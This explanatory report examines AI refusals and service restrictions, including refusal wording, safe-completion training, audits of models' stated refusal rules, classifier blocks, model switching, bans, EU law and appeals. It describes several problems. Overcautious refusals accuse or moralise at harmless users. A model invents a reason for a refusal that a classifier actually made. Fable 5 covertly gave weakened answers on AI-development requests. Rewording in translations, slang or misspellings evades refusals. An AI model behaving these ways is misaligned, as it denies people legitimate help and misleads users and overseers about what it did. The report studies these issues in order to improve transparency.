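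One user preferred blunt refusals because she could recognise them. Gentler ones that changed the subject were harder to spot, and over time they made her doubt the assistant she relied on for support. *Let Them Down Easy!* reports almost the opposite result, with the highest ratings going to the refusals that people found hardest to identify. But those participants read one vague reply to a question they had no need to ask and rated it immediately, whereas she had many personal conversations with the same assistant. Her interview reveals a harm that builds up over time, which an immediate rating would not capture, though one interview can't show what most people prefer.

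None of the three studies tested whether people understood why the system refused. The clinic's developer could test this herself by showing each draft message to 20 pet owners, taking it away, and asking them why the assistant declined, whether they felt accused of anything, and what they would do next. Once the assistant is in use, she could also count how many owners phone within an hour of a refusal.

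### Wording that accuses

Linguists who study politeness treat a refusal as a threat to the other person's "face", the self-image they present to others. The reason given for a refusal can place responsibility on the speaker, an outside authority or the person who asked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to classify refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which refused 77% of the time. GPT-5.5 sorted the refusals by the reason given. In an earlier test, its labels matched human labels in 72 of 77 cases. The clinic's messages in this table are invented.

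| Reason given | Share of refusals | Clinic's version | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics or law | 70% | "I won't help with poisoning. It is dangerous and wrong." | The owner |
| None | 23% | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Unclear |
| The system's rules | 6% | "The clinic's rules don't let me give doses." | The clinic |
| Lack of ability | 1% | "I can't assess a dog from a message." | The assistant |

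Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026.

Sympathetic wording can also imply an accusation. When asked how to paralyse somebody with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 encouraged the person to see a mental-health professional if he was having thoughts of harming others. That may be sensible there, but if the clinic's assistant added the same sentence to its reply about ibuprofen, an owner worried about his dog would see that he was being treated as a possible poisoner.

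Every prompt in the study was harmful, so a moral tone may often have been deserved. The researchers did not test how users reacted. Their main concern is requests about suicide and self-harm, where about 40% of refusals judged the request negatively, although clinical guidance asks for a non-judgemental attitude. The shame that users described to Tang and colleagues suggests this concern is justified. For the clinic, the more common problem is that a model can't always tell a harmful request from a harmless one, so wording meant for a poisoner will sometimes reach a worried owner. A reason based on the clinic's rules is safer because it suits both.

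### Judging the answer instead of the request

Traditional refusal training has a similar weakness, because it makes the model decide whether a request is acceptable, and the model can't know whether the owner really has a dog. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the content of the answer instead. The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about the written policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as a safe alternative. A much simplified reward with these properties would be

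reward = helpfulness − severity of harm

With invented scores, four answers to the owner might compare as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Severity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Signs of poisoning and advice to phone | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| The same, with a rough figure for dogs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a harmful dose for people | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

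A reward based only on whether the model refused could not distinguish the middle two answers from the last one. The reward used here scores the third answer slightly higher than the second, but a stricter clinic could reverse that order by assigning a higher severity to any figure in milligrams. The method should help most with dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes.

OpenAI reports that models trained this way were safer on dual-use requests, made less severe mistakes, and were substantially more helpful than models trained to refuse. Both human and automated evaluators preferred them. The evidence comes from controlled experiments and from a comparison of GPT-5, which had the new training, with the earlier model o3. The experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

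The new training doesn't necessarily produce answers that indicate what was left out. A safe completion can be a partial answer without usable detail, which could end with "I can't give doses here" or be as vague as the replies that people liked in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Rewarding only safety and helpfulness would not teach the model to mention the omission, so a developer who wants this should require it in the policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal and steers the model towards adding an explanation and a constructive alternative.

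### Whether models follow the rules they state

If a user asks the assistant why it refused, it will probably give a reason. Training gives a model tendencies but no record of where they came from, so the reason may be little more than a good guess. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested part of this by comparing what four models said they would refuse with what they actually refused.

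In the first stage, each model answered five questions about each of 45 kinds of harmful request, such as surveillance or risky financial advice. The questions covered what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the phrasing matters, and how it would state its policy in one sentence. Another model sorted each answer into a type of rule: refuse everything, refuse with stated exceptions, refuse depending on exceptions and phrasing, or too vague to test. In the second stage, the models received test requests in new conversations, with no reminder of what they had said. A program then calculated

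consistency = responses that matched the rule / responses the rule could predict

and averaged the result over the categories.

| Model | Categories it said it always refuses | Categories with no testable rule | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0 | 0.25 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse every request to promote a religion, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. o4-mini, the only reasoning model of the four, was the most consistent, but it did not describe its policy clearly enough to test in 13 categories. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five categories.

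The scores are less reliable than they look. The models were asked for precise rules, which may have pushed them into firmer promises than they would normally make. About three-quarters of the test requests were reworded versions of 450 originals, including translations, slang and misspellings, and all four models refused these much less often. GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% to 23%. Under every type of rule, the models should have refused these requests, so it is hard to see how GPT-4.1 reached 0.55 unless many of the reworded requests were not counted. Mittal also describes the model that sorted the rules as external to the test, but it was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four tested. This probably did little harm, since GPT-4o sorted 87% of the rules the same way. o4-mini's lead is credible because it also refused most often, but the exact scores of the other three are less certain.

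All 14,072 recorded mismatches came from clearly harmful requests. The audit therefore shows that models are often more permissive than their stated rules, whereas the dog owner's assistant may be stricter than its own. Even a perfect score would not show that a stated rule caused a particular refusal, just as a guardrail's plausible rationale does not show what produced its verdict. The clinic's developer can test the assistant's reason the same way she tested the guardrail's, by changing the fact it mentions.

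### When one component decides and another explains

In one of Mittal's examples, a content filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked the request "How do I hunt down a human?" before o4-mini could write anything. The audit counted this as a refusal by o4-mini, so part of the model's consistency may be due to the filter. Li and colleagues found similar blocks in 2% of their cases and left them out of their analysis of wording because no model had written the messages.

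The same confusion can mislead a user. Suppose the word "dangerous" in the owner's question causes the clinic's input classifier to flag it under "dangerous substances". The clinic's software blocks the question, then prompts a language model to write a polite refusal. If the software doesn't pass on the category, the model has no information about why the question was blocked. It might write "I can't give veterinary advice online", which sounds reasonable for a clinic but has nothing to do with the block. The owner may then waste time rewording his question to sound less like a request for advice.

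An output classifier can cause the same trouble at a later stage. The main model may have written a good answer, with the signs of poisoning and advice to phone, before the classifier replaced it with an apology. If the owner asks "Why won't you tell me?", the main model may receive a conversation record that shows the apology as its own reply. It has no access to the classifier's score or policy, and may have no information that a classifier exists. It can still produce a fluent reason for the refusal, even though the classifier made that decision.

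Users sometimes suspect that a refusal comes from a separate safety system. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues described a "safety model" that interrupted her conversations about prayer and ritual, and said that blunt refusals clearly came from somewhere other than the main system. She may have been right, but a user can't confirm this from the wording, because the main model can also produce stock phrases.

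The developer can avoid most of these false reasons by writing the message for each category in advance and having the software choose it from the record of the block. For "dangerous substances", it might be:

```
An automatic check stopped your question because it seemed to be
about dangerous substances. The check can make mistakes.
If your pet may have swallowed something harmful, phone us now.
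When we are closed, use the emergency number below.
```

This message accurately reports which component acted and how it classed the question, without accusing the owner of anything. It doesn't explain why the classifier flagged the question, which nobody at the clinic knows. The software should also add the record of the block to the conversation that the main model receives. If the owner then asks why the question was blocked, the model can repeat what the record contains instead of making up a reason.

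## Notice, reasons and appeal when a service restricts use

A refusal affects one message, but a service can also impose lasting restrictions. If the dog owner rewords his question several times and the clinic's guardrail flags every version, the software might pass his later messages to a weaker model, stop answering his questions about medicines, send him a warning or close his account. He would notice a closed account at once, but he might never notice a weaker model and so couldn't contest it.

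### What a useful notice contains

The owner needs to know what the service restricted, which rule it applied, whether a machine or a person decided, how long the restriction will last and how to contest it.

| | Switch to another model | Reduced features | Warning | Suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Which model answered instead of the usual one | Which features stopped and which still work | Nothing yet, but which messages caused the warning | Whether the user has lost one product or the whole account |
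| Rule | The subject that the check detected | The rule and what triggered it | The rule that each message broke | The rule and any earlier warnings |
| Who decided | Usually an automatic check | A check, a person or both | A check, a person or both | Whether a person reviewed the case first |
| How long | One message or the rest of the conversation | An end time or a condition for lifting it | How long the warning counts | An end date, or "permanent" |
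| How to contest it | Report the mistake or retry | Ask for a review | Reply before it leads to a suspension | Appeal to a person, and retrieve data meanwhile |

If the clinic restricted the owner's use for a day, it might send him this:

```
Until 14:10 tomorrow, this assistant can book appointments for you
but can't answer questions about medicines.
An automatic check put three of your messages under rule M2
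(harmful doses). Nobody at the clinic has read them yet.
To have a vet review this, press "Review". We reply within two hours.
If your pet may be ill, phone us now. Don't wait for the review.
```

He can use this to decide whether to wait, appeal or phone. Without the end time, he couldn't tell whether an appeal was worth the trouble.

### Model switching

OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router might move sensitive or emotional conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier described the router much more narrowly, as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

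Paying subscribers objected to the switching. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn it off and that it was unclear when it happened. Turley's statement was a response to these complaints, but users still had to suspect a switch before they could ask about it.

OpenAI also used switching for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in early 2026. It used classifiers to look for signs of cyberattacks and sent risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety* that it was still refining how it notified users. By the end of April, users saw a rerouting notice and could report mistakes with a command, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026).

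Anthropic hid a different kind of restriction in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The service visibly passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. But for requests about developing cutting-edge AI models, Fable 5 itself gave deliberately weaker answers without notifying the user. One policy expert called this "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

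Anthropic apologised and reversed the secrecy about a day after the release. It told Fortune that users would see when a flagged request went to another model, Opus 4.8, and that developers using its API, the interface through which their software calls the model, would receive a reason. The restriction stayed, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The change still matters because an engineer who receives a secretly weakened answer may build on it, then spend days looking for a fault in her own work.

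According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a conversation switches to a weaker model, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless they change back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

Anthropic lists the subjects that trigger a switch but does not promise that the notice will name the one involved. Users may find it hard to guess the subject because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the cause may be text they never typed. They can report a mistake through a feedback button, but Anthropic doesn't offer to review the individual block. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it also charges for some requests that its classifiers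 block before the model writes anything, even when the request is a legitimate biology question.

Developers have to do more of this work themselves. On the API, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping and status code 200, which normally signals success. If the clinic's software checked only for error codes, the dog owner might get an empty reply. A developer can ask the API to retry with Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the response then includes a note of what happened.

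### Extra checks, warnings and suspensions

Some restrictions depend on what a person did earlier. According to OpenAI's help page on additional safety checks in June 2026, an account that sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology could have every request it made to two GPT-5.6 models checked. A vet who asked about toxins in the morning might wait longer for help with a spreadsheet in the afternoon.

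During such a check, OpenAI tells the user about the delay and offers a faster, less capable model, which the user can decline. The message doesn't identify a rule or the earlier requests. According to the help page, the notice comes from an automated system and doesn't by itself mean that the user broke a policy. OpenAI gives no fixed end date because new activity can extend the checks. Clicking the thumbs-down button doesn't remove them. OpenAI asks users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake to send support the exact message, the time and the request ID.

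A formal warning carries more risk for the user. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes it as a chance to change course, although further violations may lead to permanent deactivation. Users can appeal through a link in the warning email. The page lists common causes, such as harmful content and attempts to bypass filters, but a general list won't help someone who has sent hundreds of messages work out which ones caused the warning. In its moderation policy, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" people of the details and reasons when it acts against them.

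Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated policy violations, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Banned users can log in to appeal, delete their account or export their data, though Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused an organisation, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

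For API customers, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the entire account, so the clinic's developer could receive a warning because of what a few pet owners typed. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw API access to some models if it suspects cyberattacks, in which case it returns the error code `cyber_policy`. If the developer records which pet owner sent each message, she can deal with one person's misuse without shutting everybody out.

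ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a Google policy that lets the company suspend a user's access to its generative AI services and, for severe or repeated violations, to the whole Google Account. Suspending the account could also cut off the user's email and photographs, so a notice has to make the scope of the suspension clear. The quoted terms don't describe the notice or the appeal.

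### Tracking moderation from outside

A company can also change what its model refuses without notifying anyone, and no single user would see the pattern. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a system to detect such changes. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, assuming that neutral encyclopedia text should rarely need moderating. In summer 2025, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, starting a new round about every two weeks. A program counted refusals by searching the replies for error messages and phrases such as "I can't repeat".

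GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused about 2.6% overall, but it refused 31% of pages on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. The researchers also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing 20%.

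These percentages come from at most ten pages per topic, so the rise was two pages for abortion and at most four for Israel. To check the rise on abortion, the team sent some of the prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring had recorded no refusals of that page. A single run can therefore miss a page that the model usually refuses, and the rise on Israel would need the same check.

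The test may also measure something besides moderation. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the text's length as the reason. One such refusal was for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, although the model repeated more than 380 longer pages. Length can't be the whole explanation, but a model that tends not to copy long articles might still answer ordinary questions about the same subjects. The count also leaves out replies that summarise or shorten the text without notice. Dai and colleagues found such replies increasingly common in newer models, so GPT-5's lower refusal rate doesn't prove that it withholds less.

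An outsider can't infer why a rate changed. The abortion refusals increased in the week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills, but a routine model update could have coincided with the vote. The researchers' accounts may also be treated differently from other people's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is using "account trust signals" to reduce false positives. Classifier scores also drift. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research in which scores from Perspective API, a toxic-text detector, changed enough over time to alter the ranking of the models it was used to compare.

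Better monitoring would be expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and that repeating the prompts to measure random variation could multiply that cost by 100. A company could answer many of the same questions with a dated list of its policy and model changes.

### What EU law requires

Suppose some of the clinic's customers live in Ireland, where EU law applies. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers hosting services, which store information that users provide. A host must send a user a statement of reasons if it restricts them because it considers their content illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include hiding or removing content, stopping payments, and suspending the account or all or part of the service. The statement must give the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools, the ways to seek redress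 and, where relevant, how long the restriction lasts. This is close to the notice described above. A ban for opening an account in an unsupported country would probably fall outside Article 17, because it isn't based on the user's content.

Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which are hosts that also distribute users' content to the public, and it exempts most small companies. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge about decisions to restrict use for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the process can't be fully automated.

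An AI assistant fits these categories only in part. A service that stores private chats is arguably a host, but it doesn't publish them. Publicly shared chats and custom assistants in a public store look more like platform content. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* cites Article 24(1), which sets a duty for online platforms. This suggests the company accepts platform duties for at least some features.

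On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had classified a chatbot this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI must meet extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks, by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The designation doesn't create a right to a statement of reasons for each refused question, because Articles 17 and 20 of the Act depend on whether a service is a host or a platform.

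Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them, such as rejecting a loan application. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but not safety components of critical infrastructure. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 probably delays it in practice.

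Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts. Someone who needs an AI service to earn a living might argue that the article also covers a ban from that service.

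| Law | Who must comply | One refused question | Suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Hosts | Probably not covered | Covered if the ban concerns the user's content |
| DSA, Article 20 | Online platforms, except most small ones | Probably not covered | Covered if the ban concerns content on a platform |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using most high-risk systems | Not covered unless it forms part of a high-risk decision | Usually not covered |
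| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations deciding about people by automated means | Rarely significant enough | Possibly covered if the effects are serious and no person was meaningfully involved |

A user could argue that a refusal suspends part of the service under Article 17, but that wording fits the loss of a feature much better than a refusal to answer one question. The dog owner therefore probably has no right under any of the four to learn why the assistant wouldn't discuss ibuprofen.

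### Whether reasons and appeals work

Most evidence on appeals comes from social platforms. Agence Europe reports Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and got 30% of them overturned. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes with platforms, had made over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). These rates show that appeals can correct many mistakes, but they don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

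A reviewer also needs the evidence behind a restriction. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. Outside review of a ban from an AI service could be even harder, because it might require private conversations, the model's replies and the classifier's records.

The available figures for Anthropic are much lower. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports that about 3.3% of appeals succeeded and about 0.12% of banned accounts were restored on appeal, so fewer than 4% of banned accounts appealed. These figures are second-hand. They could reflect accurate bans, large numbers of fraudulent accounts or an appeal process that rarely finds mistakes.

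Research on whether giving reasons reduces repeat violations also comes from social platforms. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals was associated with fewer later removals. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. The study was observational, so other differences between communities that explain removals and those that don't may account for the result. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) reported a randomised experiment in a Reddit science forum. Displaying the rules at the top of discussions raised newcomers' compliance by more than eight percentage points, but this tested advance notice, not reasons given after a violation.

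These results may not carry over to AI assistants. People who post on Reddit may care what their audience thinks, while a conversation with an assistant is private. A user who is given a reason can also reword the request within seconds. If flags then fall, users may be following the rule or may have learned to avoid the classifier. To find out which, a company could tell a random half of the users it warns exactly which rule and messages triggered the warning, and send the rest a general warning. Reviewers who didn't know which warning each user had received could then check samples of later conversations, including some that the classifier didn't flag.
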